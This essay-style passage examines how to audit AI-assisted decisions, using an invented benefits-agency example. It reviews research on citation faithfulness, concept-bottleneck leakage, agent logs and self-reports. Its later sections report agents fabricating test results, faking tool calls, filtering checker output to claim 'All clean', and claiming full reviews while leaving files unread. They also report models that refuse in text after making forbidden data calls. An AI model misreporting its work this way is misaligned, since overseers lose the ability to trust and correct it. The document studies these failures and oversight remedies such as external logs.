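The intervention test can reveal this. If the agency sorted claims by a fixed score, removing some claims could only move the others up. So when the auditor raises the threshold to four, any claim in the top 50 that still qualifies should stay there. If some drop out, the ranking depends on something else, such as which claims appear next to each other or chance variation in the model's output. Passing this check wouldn't show that the ranking is readable, because an opaque model can also give each claim a fixed score.

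The agency could instead have the model write the ranking into the query, for example by sorting on the number of address changes and keeping the first 50. The engine would then do the sorting, and a claimant could read the criterion. But if 30 claims tie for the last 10 places, SQL lets the engine return any 10 of them, and it may return a different 10 next time. Breaking ties, for example by claim date and then claim number, would settle the order.

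The model can also re-enter the process in ways other than ranking. It might drop rows that look like duplicates, or write a digest that staff read instead of the 400 files. The agency might also ask it to justify its ranking by citing documents from each claimant's file. Staff could check whether a cited document supports what the model wrote, but this would not tell them whether the model had used that document to produce the ranking.

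Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally affected the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may answer from memory and then attach a retrieved page that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, and a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong.

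Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. They took short phrases from its answers, typically a name such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents that did not support the answer, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when it was a random one, in 57% when the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when the model had earlier cited it for something else.

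This is good evidence that the model often chose citations by matching words. The 57% is a rate for documents that the experimenters had doctored, so it doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, although Wallat and colleagues come close to claiming this in their abstract. They acknowledge that they studied only one model and assumed that the extra text did not change how it arrived at its answer. A more direct test would be to change the relevant fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer would still need some interpretation, because the model might have used its memory or another document instead.

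### Stated decisions and actual calls

Agents often state a decision just before acting on it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker to measure how often their stated decisions matched their actions. In some runs, each model had to reason, write its decision on a labelled line (fold, check, call or raise), and then output the move in a fixed format. The game software carried out only the move, so the labelled line had no direct effect on the game.

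The move contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang also tried a cruder method, which searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the decision. This gave contradiction rates of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite. Most of that was measurement error, because players mention moves they then reject, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger". A reviewer who skims an agent's reasoning for its decision could easily make the same mistake.

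The larger gap was between the reasoning and the decision. In a further test, the models also wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning at which paying to stay in breaks even) and the rule to apply. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The difference was well over 0.05, so the rule required a raise, but Haiku called on the grounds that its hand was only marginally strong.

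Haiku misapplied its own stated rule in this way in 11.3% of decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%. Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious, which suggests that the model could do the comparison but that a cautious assessment of the hand overrode the result. In a separate comparison, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the misapplication rate, from 13.9% to 6.8%.

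These results are reassuring about short, explicit statements that come right before an action. They don't extend to long plans, which coding agents sometimes abandon. They also don't show that the labelled line determines the move, because Wang compared the lines with the moves but didn't test whether editing a line changed the move. The two might agree because the line influenced the move, or because the move was fixed before the model wrote either. A developer can avoid the question by having the software execute the labelled line. The line and the move would then always match, though the line might still contradict the reasoning above it.

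A mismatch between a model's text and its actions can be more serious when the text is a refusal. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance, employment and law, and asked for data the models were not supposed to retrieve. The dataset has 17,420 runs, including controls with legitimate requests. Software checked the tool calls and the final text separately, and counted the runs in which the model refused in its text but had made a forbidden call.

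With neutral instructions, this happened in between 2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 21% (GPT-5.2) of runs. When the instructions stressed privacy and authorisation, the rates fell to between 1% and 7%, but there were still 219 cases across all six models. Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message. A model might have fetched the records, then identified the problem and declined to pass them on. But it had still made the call, and a supervisor who read only the final message would think it hadn't. Newer versions of most of these models have since been released, so the rates may be out of date.

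### What a determined outcome leaves open

When premise 2 holds, the artifact accurately shows how the outcome followed from it. This is true of the benefits query as long as no model processes the list afterwards.

However, an account can pass the intervention test and still be uninformative. For example, if a query just lists 400 claim numbers, deleting a number removes that claim from the results, but nobody could learn from the query what the 400 claims have in common.

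Language models sometimes write programs like this. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write programs that would solve scheduling problems and puzzles, and told them to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of cases the model began solving the problem in its written reasoning, and in 77% it reached a complete answer there. Most programs still computed the answer independently. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 reused some or all of the model's answer, and 47 of those just printed it. When the model's answer was wrong, all 19 of the programs that printed it and could be checked were also wrong, while 32% of the programs that computed the answer independently were right.

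An auditor can expose a program of this kind by changing the data instead of the artifact. A program that prints a stored answer will print the same answer whatever the new data contain. Amonkar and colleagues also found a way to prevent the problem on two of their tasks. They replaced the names, times and places in each problem with placeholders and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The amount of text the models devoted to solving the problems fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. The benefits agency already has this protection, because it gives the model a description of the database and not the claims themselves. It would lose that protection if it let the model browse the claims before writing the query.

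A program can also perform a real calculation on numbers that the model made up. One question in *PAL* lists some furniture, fridges and food and asks how many vegetables there are. The program contains a table of five vegetables with their quantities and adds them up to get seven. The model decided what counts as a vegetable before the program ran. That judgement is easy to check, but others are not. *MuSR* (2023) includes problems about assigning people to tasks based on a story. The model writes a program that gives each person a skill score for each task, gives each pair a score for how well they work together, and adds up the scores for every possible assignment.

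*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin et al., 2026) points out that an agent's reasoning can likewise guide everything it does next even when it rests on an assumption that no evidence supports. In the *MuSR* programs, the addition is correct and the scores determine who gets which task. A reader can lower one person's score, run the program again and see whether the assignment changes. The program does not show whether the story justified the original score, or whether that score reflects anything besides skill.

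## Whether the artifact's terms mean what they say

Premise 3 is that the artifact's terms mean what they say. A system can satisfy premise 2, that the artifact determines the outcome, and still fail this one. For example, if a points table multiplies an "unstable housing" score of 0.8 by a fixed weight, the score contributes the same amount to the total whether it measures housing or something else in the claimant's file.

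The risk is greatest when an opaque model supplies the numbers. Researchers have studied this risk mainly in concept bottleneck models, which put a list of named concepts between a neural network and its final prediction.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. A neural network *g* turns an input *x*, such as an X-ray, into values *ĉ* for the named concepts. A second, usually much smaller model *f* then predicts the result *ŷ* from those values alone:

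*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

Here *ĉ* is the artifact and *f* is the executor. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a model of this kind to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. Its ten concepts were features radiologists already use for this, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another of their models identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

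If the knee model mistakes a blemish on the image for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct the bone-spur value and rerun the second step. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the radiologists' labels in the dataset. The grade runs from 0 to 3, and correcting two of the ten concepts cut its typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

They trained the models in three ways. Independent training fits *g* to predict the concepts from the images, and separately fits *f* to predict the grade from the true concepts. Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to *g*'s predictions, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

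Σ [*L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*)],

where *L*_Y penalises errors in the final prediction, *L*_C penalises errors in the concepts, and *λ* sets how much the concepts count. A small *λ* allows the network to bend the concepts if this improves the final prediction.

On the birds, joint training gave an error rate of 19.9%, compared with about 24% for the other two methods and 17.5% for an ordinary network without named concepts. But when Koh and colleagues trained the knee model jointly with *λ* = 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. If the predicted values measured the concepts they were named after, such as bone spurs, the true values should have helped. The second step had apparently learned to rely on something else in the predicted values.

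### Information the name does not mention

Researchers call this leakage. To define it, they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*C*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*C*).

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label *Y*, in bits, and *H*(*Y*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the concept *C*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, say that a concept leaks information about the label when its predicted value *Ĉ* reveals more about the label than its true value does:

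*I*(*Ĉ*;*Y*) > *I*(*C*;*Y*).

Suppose the benefits agency replaced its query with a concept bottleneck model. A network reads each claimant's letters and scores concepts such as "unstable housing". A points table then uses the scores to predict whether a review would find an overpayment. If the facts about claimants' housing remove 0.1 bits of uncertainty about overpayments and the "unstable housing" score removes 0.3, at least 0.2 bits must come from something else in the letters.

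Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage can also occur without it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) sequentially trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Half the remaining digits were odd, so the model's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 3s and 4s in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* and got 67%. When they rounded each concept value to yes or no, accuracy fell to 50.5%.

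The network could do this because it outputs a probability, which depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Even if every picture is clearly a "no", some lie further from the boundary than others, so the probabilities still carry some information about how the pictures differ. In the test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the output for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with a picture's position along the main direction of variation among the pictures. That position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

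Mahinpei and colleagues also ran a test on artificial data in which the concepts were relevant and the network predicted them with 87% accuracy. This test avoids a possible objection to the earlier result, that a network that has never seen a 4 can hardly have learned what a 4 is. A model that used the true concepts got the label right in 74.5% of cases, while one that used the predicted concepts got it right in 95.9%. The predicted concepts were more useful despite their mistakes because they carried information about the input that the true concepts left out.

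### Why rounding helps, and when it doesn't

Lockhart and colleagues made a simpler dataset, "blobs", to show how leakage works. It consists of points on a plane in four clusters. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters or the lower two, and the labels alternate from one cluster to the next. The soft values below are illustrative, calculated by applying the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^−*h*), to the height *h* of each cluster's centre.

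| Height of centre | True concept | Label | Soft value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label, because each value of the concept occurs equally often with both labels. But the four soft values are all different, so a second step that has learned to tell them apart can recover the label. Its accuracy was 0.856 with soft values and 0.495 with rounded ones. Rounding removes the effect here because the concept is easy to predict, so the rounded value is nearly always the true one.

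Rounding also discards real uncertainty. In another dataset, the points with one label lie where the concept cannot be determined, so a value near one half is a strong clue to the label. Accuracy was 0.997 with soft values and 0.519 with rounded ones. Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running the network many times with random parts switched off, rounding each answer and averaging the results. This raised accuracy to 0.952 on this dataset, while accuracy on the blobs was still only 0.497, where a higher figure would have meant leakage.

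A list of yes-or-no concepts can also predict well when the concepts mean nothing. Mahinpei and colleagues drew 100 random straight boundaries through the space of possible digit pictures and treated each boundary as a concept, with its value set by the side a picture fell on. From the rounded values alone, a model told odd digits from even with 78% accuracy. This need not be leakage by the formal definition, since the true values of these concepts are just as informative. But it means that good predictions from a long list of concepts are weak evidence that the names matter. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a similar result for soft values. If straight boundaries can separate the classes using the *d* numbers that describe an image, with high probability they can still do so after random concepts replace those numbers, as long as the number of concepts is large enough in proportion to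 *d*.

A short list of yes-or-no answers is safer than a list of decimal numbers, because ten yes-or-no answers can carry at most ten bits, while ten decimal numbers have no comparable limit.

### Measuring leakage

A network can predict the concepts accurately and still have severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both predicted the concepts and the labels almost perfectly. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the first model did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the second did 67 percentage points worse than that predictor. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "yes" when accuracy is measured, but a second step that relies on the difference between them will fail when someone replaces both with 1.

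Parisini and colleagues therefore score leakage directly. For concept *i*, their concepts-task score is

max(0, [*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ;*Y*) − *I*(*C*ᵢ;*Y*)] / *H*(*Y*)),

the extra information about the label as a share of all the uncertainty about it. A companion score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true ones do. Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when true values replaced all their predicted concepts. The lowest figure came from photographs of skin lesions, one of the two real-world datasets. There the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models (0.49² ≈ 0.24), so it is a useful warning but no substitute for testing corrections.

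The subtraction can also hide leakage, because a badly predicted concept value may lose as much relevant information as it gains from elsewhere. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead estimate *I*(*Y*;*Ĉ*|*C*), the information the predicted concepts add about *Y* when the true concepts are already known. This avoids the cancellation, but they tested it mostly on synthetic data.

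Parisini and colleagues also found that leakage increased when *λ* was low, when concept values could hold more detail than a yes-or-no label, and when important concepts were missing from the list. In seven of nine comparisons, it increased when the last step was a simple weighted sum and the true relation between concepts and label was more complicated. Simplifying the last step may therefore not improve oversight. If a points table is too simple for its task, training can push the missing complexity into the numbers that the table adds up, where nobody can read it.

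In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the network may encode signs of spread in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread too.

### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

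Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards the network for making each value contain everything about its concept but does not penalise it for including anything else. In the worst case, one value could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

They add a penalty on *I*(*Z*ⱼ;*X*|*C*ⱼ), the information that the *j*th value *Z*ⱼ carries about the input *X* beyond the concept *C*ⱼ. In practice, a small additional model predicts the value from the true concept, and training penalises the network for the small model's errors. This prediction is easy if the value depends only on the concept.

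Corrections can be arbitrary for the same reason. If a person tells the model that a bird does have red wings, the software must turn "yes" into a number. But the value for red wings may have been storing other things too, so no single number is the right translation. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values for "yes" and the 5th for "no", which overwrites whatever else the value contained.

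The title seems too strong for models that round their concepts to yes-or-no values before the second step, since those values limit what can pass through. It fits models with soft values much better.

### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled scales, for example, a model that uses only the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. The input *X* then contains information about the label *Y* that the concepts *C* do not, so *I*(*Y*;*X*|*C*) > 0, and a model that isn't allowed to use that information will be less accurate.

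One way to let it through is a side channel, an additional route from the input to the final step:

*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*, *r*(*x*)),

where *r*(*x*) is a set of numbers without names. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. It identified the species in 73.3% of cases, while a model limited to the same 22 concepts managed 47.6%. They predicted the concepts about equally well.

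A side channel would normally make correcting concepts less effective, because the final step can get its information from the unnamed numbers and ignore the concepts. To counter this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a training term that penalises errors in the final prediction when all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. With this term, correcting concepts improved the predictions. The final step also used the concepts much as the restricted model did. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five largest weights fell on the same concepts as the restricted model's, compared with 2.0 without the term. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the unnamed numbers supply what the concepts lack while the information about each concept stays in the value that a person would correct.

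This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin corrections, although Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky models become almost impossible to correct. It is weaker evidence that the model is readable. Comparing the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and the large gain in accuracy suggests that the model relies heavily on the unnamed numbers. The paper also sets aside the worry that leaked information may include spurious patterns that make a model unfair, on the grounds that all neural networks have this problem. That may be reasonable in a debate about model design, but a benefits agency couldn't ignore the risk of unfairness.

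A side channel can also make a leakage score misleadingly low. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, reports that one of four models had the lowest scores on the two measures by Parisini and colleagues, 0.0017 and 0.0000. The model scores so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts contain little leaked information, but they don't determine the outcome, so the model fails premise 2.

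### Corrections that make things worse

Few users would correct every one of a model's concepts, although testing a model after such corrections is convenient for researchers. A claimant might correct only one entry. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies these partial corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, as is Christopher Banerji, who worked with Parisini on the leakage scores.

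They prove that a model can come as close as one likes to meeting both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions and still do arbitrarily badly after a correction. The final step may have learned to offset a mistaken concept with unnamed numbers. Suppose the agency's network tends to overstate unstable housing for people who write long letters, and an unnamed number lowers their total to make up for it. If a claimant gets the housing score corrected, the unnamed number still lowers the total, which is now too low. The error could also go the other way and put someone on the review list because they corrected their record.

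Verghese and colleagues then tested bird classifiers on 80 lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average prediction was at some point worse than with no corrections. A new training term, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this to 51.4%. It also reduced the average size of the worst setback by 93%, with almost no change in accuracy. These figures are averages over many pictures, so a correction that does no harm on average could still make the prediction worse for a particular picture or, in a benefits system, a particular person.

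Some of the dispute now looks settled. Soft concept values often encode information beyond the concepts they are named for, even when the concepts are accurate. This leakage sometimes makes corrections harmful, but developers can reduce the harm by training and testing for partial corrections as well as complete ones. The remaining dispute is whether a partly explained prediction is good enough. For identifying birds, an extra 26 points of accuracy seems ample reason to accept some unnamed numbers. In a benefits decision, the unnamed numbers are the part a claimant cannot challenge, so the agency would need a much stronger reason to use them.

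### Misleading labels and proxies in a query

The original benefits query does not have this kind of leakage. Its column "address_changes" holds a whole number from the agency's records, and the query checks only whether that number is at least three. But a plain column can still mislead a reader because its name is wrong or because what it correctly measures is associated with something else.

The name is wrong if the column also counts clerical corrections. The language model had only a description of the database, so it would have assumed the name was accurate, as most readers would. An auditor can check by comparing a sample of records with the case files. Suppose 10 of 50 randomly chosen claims on the list have fewer than three real moves. Then about 80 of the 400 claims are probably there by mistake, give or take 40. The agency can fix this by counting only real moves.

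A proxy is a variable that stands in for another because the two tend to go together. "Address changes" might count moves perfectly and still stand in for renting, or for having recently migrated. Suppose half of the 10,000 claimants rent, and the query selects 7% of renters and 1% of everyone else. The list then contains 350 renters and 50 others, so it is 87.5% renters, even though every record is correct and the column's name is accurate.

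Whether a proxy is a fault depends on what it stands in for and how the agency wants to use it. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which can help a model predict arthritis even if the swelling does not cause it. Moving often might likewise be a fair clue that someone has forgotten to report a change in their household. It might also stand in for nationality, even though the query never mentions it. An auditor cannot tell which of these is happening from the column's name, and has to compare the people on the list with other claimants.

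Leakage can make a proxy much harder to find. Anyone who reads the query can see that it uses address changes and ask who moves most often. In the model that reads letters, the score for "unstable housing" might partly reflect how fluently a claimant writes, and so whether they grew up speaking the language, but a reader of the points table would see only housing. The same could happen in a query if the agency stored the network's scores in an ordinary database column. A condition like "housing_stability < 0.4" would look as simple as the one on address changes, but checking what it measured would require examining the network that produced the scores.

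## Whether the record shows everything the system did

Premise 4 is that the record includes everything that mattered. With a single query, the benefits agency only has to save the query and that night's copy of the table. Keeping a complete record is harder if the agency uses an agent that can try several queries before choosing one. Suppose the agent tries a threshold of two address changes and gets 1,100 claims, tries five and gets 90, then settles on three, which gives 400. The final query looks the same as it would if the agent had tried no others. Only the discarded attempts suggest that the agent may have picked the threshold to get a list of convenient length.

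### Three records and who writes them

An agent can leave three records of a task: a stated plan written beforehand, an action log of its tool calls, and a self-report written at the end. The model writes the plan and the self-report, so either can contain its errors about its own work. The surrounding software records each tool call as it carries it out, so those errors don't change the log. If an agent reports running a test and the log contains no test, an auditor should normally trust the log.

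The log still depends on which commands the agent chooses to run, because it records their output. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". The log accurately recorded the one remaining line, which showed the number of files checked and that the tool had applied no fixes. A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages.

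An agent with enough access might also tamper with the record. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from one incident (cited in Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). False self-reports also occur outside research datasets. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had given a false account of its conduct.

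### How much of the log reaches the report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) is the largest comparison of the three records. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls from developers working with coding agents on their own projects. A language model extracted the planned steps and the claims from the agents' text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing, to compare them.

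Write *P* for the plan, *L* for the log and *R* for the report, each as a sequence of action types. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

Div = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|.

LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |*P*| is the number of planned steps. A third measure, called repair, compares the report with both of the other records:

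Rep = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|.

It is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose the agency's agent plans to read the database description, write a query and run a test. It reads two files and writes the query but doesn't run the test, then reports that it wrote and tested the query. The planned steps are read, write and execute, and the logged actions are read, read and write. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The report refers to one of the three logged actions, so omission is 2/3.

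The remaining measure, recoverability, tests how well a language model can list the types of action the report implies when given only the report. The F1 score combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of logged actions that the model listed. The number of sessions varies because each measure needs different records.

| Measure | Sessions | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 |
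| Recoverability | 5,289 | 0.202 |
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 |
| Repair | 2,327 | 0.105 |

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say the recoverability score means a reader could rebuild about a fifth of the log, but the reader was a model and had to recover only the types of action, not their details. Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

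The 9.4% figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I edited twelve files" would count as referring to one. An honest report of that size could therefore refer to at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%. The average is higher because some sessions were much shorter. Recoverability has a similar ceiling, since a list of four correct actions scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13, against a log of 59.

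The result on repair is more informative. Reports didn't generally lean toward the plan (the median score was zero), but they leaned toward it more the further the agent departed from it. A rise in divergence from 0 to 1 went with a rise of 0.77 in repair. Both measures use the same log, so a short log could have raised both, but the figure was still 0.73 after allowing for the length of all three records. When agents followed their plans exactly, the typical report fitted the log better than the plan. A reader who relies on the report is therefore most likely to be misled when the agent has departed from its plan.

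Some cases are worse than a misleading order of events. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had only read files and searched the text of the tests, without ever running them. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the agents may have believed these statements, and the logs cannot show whether they did.

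The study doesn't establish how common such claims are. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, and a human coder checked 99 of its verdicts. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the coder accepted 36%. The 36% isn't an estimate for reports in general, because the sample was drawn to cover each type of verdict. All of the sessions involved coding, and 83% used Claude Code, so an agent that selects benefit claims might report its work quite differently.

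Yang and colleagues provide a better estimate for coding, from the same collection of sessions. One of them compared 435 reports with the records by hand, and another verified the results. In 162 of the reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They present this figure as describing only their sample, because the developers had volunteered their logs and the sampling was uneven. But those problems seem unlikely to make a rare fault show up in a third of reports.

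### Which omissions matter

A defender of short reports could reasonably reply that a summary has to leave out most of what happened, or it would be as long as the log. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) took 96 tasks that agents had carried out on the web and marked the steps a person would need to check the answer. The agents took 12.3 steps per task on average, of which 3.1 were needed. The rest were steps such as scrolling, loading home pages and following dead ends. So a report that leaves out 90% of actions isn't defective for that reason alone.

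An omission matters if knowing the missing fact would change what the reader does next. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, come close to measuring this. They had agents work on 37 software repairs, generated 4,799 questions about the state of the work, and had a model answer them. The model answered 52.0% correctly from the agents' reports and 92.7% from the full record. Many of the questions were about details that few supervisors would need, but the gap was almost as large on 125 questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision (55% and 91%).

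In one case, an agent discovered that its repair might cause some users to get a server error instead of being logged out if they changed their password and then visited the site from another device. The agent didn't convey this in its progress reports. The developer would probably have wanted to know before accepting the repair, but had no reason to ask.

Short reports could also include more information than they do. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite reports using the full record, at about the same total length, the score rose from 67% to 75% on the subset they tested. Mentioning a missing event without its details didn't help. Adding the details raised the score by 19 points, partly because the researchers chose them knowing the correct answers.

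The most serious omissions may be the things an agent never looked at. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files containing planted defects. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as reading the file. In 53% of these runs it claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. When the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, it missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% when it covered every file.

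Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their readers knew that someone had to look again. A reader who believes a false claim will treat the unread files as safe. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, found a similar pattern in a small sample. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, but none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. A reviewer with little time should probably check the claims of success first.

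### What a complete log leaves out

If the agency logs every tool call, the log might show that the agent opened claimants' medical records, but not whether anyone had allowed it to. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example. A firm's agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms it in the chat window. The firm's policy requires a separate server to issue a permission naming both the recipient and the attachment. The server has no such permission for this email, so the email breaks the policy even though the agent's log contains the user's confirmation.

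A log can also contain a successful check that doesn't support the agent's conclusion. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tried to repair a plugin that froze a program at startup. It tested the plugin with a simulated stand-in for the program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the program froze again on the user's next attempt. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, but the healthy result came from the old version.

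Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims that the agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% were overstatements of this kind. Many of these overstatements came with real edits and passing tests. To judge a check, a reader has to know what it tested and under what conditions. An entry in the agency's log that a query ran successfully means only that the database returned a result without an error, and the column might still count clerical corrections as moves.

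A log lists only the actions that took place, so it is harder to see what the agent never searched. Smyth and colleagues could identify unread files because they knew which files the agent was supposed to read. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking evidence about agents, makes this a general rule that omissions can be seen only by comparison with a set fixed in advance. The agency could require its agent to look for missing start dates and to compare the selected claims with a random sample, which would make a missing check easy to notice. This doesn't help with checks nobody thought to require, or with options the model considered and dropped without calling a tool.

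### Logs kept outside the agent

The argument so far depends on the log being complete, which an auditor may also have to establish. One common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If an outside party holds a copy of the latest code, altering an entry later will produce a mismatch. But the chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged.

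Zhao proves a more general version of this. Suppose an agent sent two emails, both with permission, and its log lists both. In a second case, it also sent a third email without permission and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict. An auditor who never wants to be wrong therefore can't confirm that every email had permission. Just one email without a permission is enough to disprove the claim, provided that the list of permissions is complete.

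The remedy is a second record that the agent and its operators cannot change. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The auditor still has to find out who sent the fourth, since a person may have used the account. Zhao also cites a test of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain over the agent software's own log caught none and a log kept outside that software caught all 28. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that Chan and colleagues had already proposed activity logs and monitoring outside the agent in 2024, because nobody can assume that an agent will describe itself reliably.

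The benefits agency could do this fairly easily, because database engines can keep their own list of queries. If the engine's list has five queries and the agent's log has one, the auditor knows four are missing from the agent's log. The engine would not record a query that the agent ran on a copy of the table elsewhere, so the agency would also have to prevent the agent from making copies. A different team should control the engine's log, or the people under audit could edit both logs. EU law will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

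### Tying each claim to its evidence

Even a complete and trustworthy log may be too long for anyone to read. Several designs therefore link each claim in a report to the log entries that support it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns a session into a graph, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the files, commands and checks behind it. Fixed rules extract the raw records, but a language model matches them to claims. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these links can be wrong. They present two case studies but do not measure whether reviewers find more errors.

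*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) relies less on a model's judgement. Each claim must cite a source, such as a particular tool call, and software checks simple facts, such as whether the call happened, what order the calls came in, and whether a required action is missing. This would catch a report of passing tests when no test had run, but it wouldn't show whether a test that did run was the right one.

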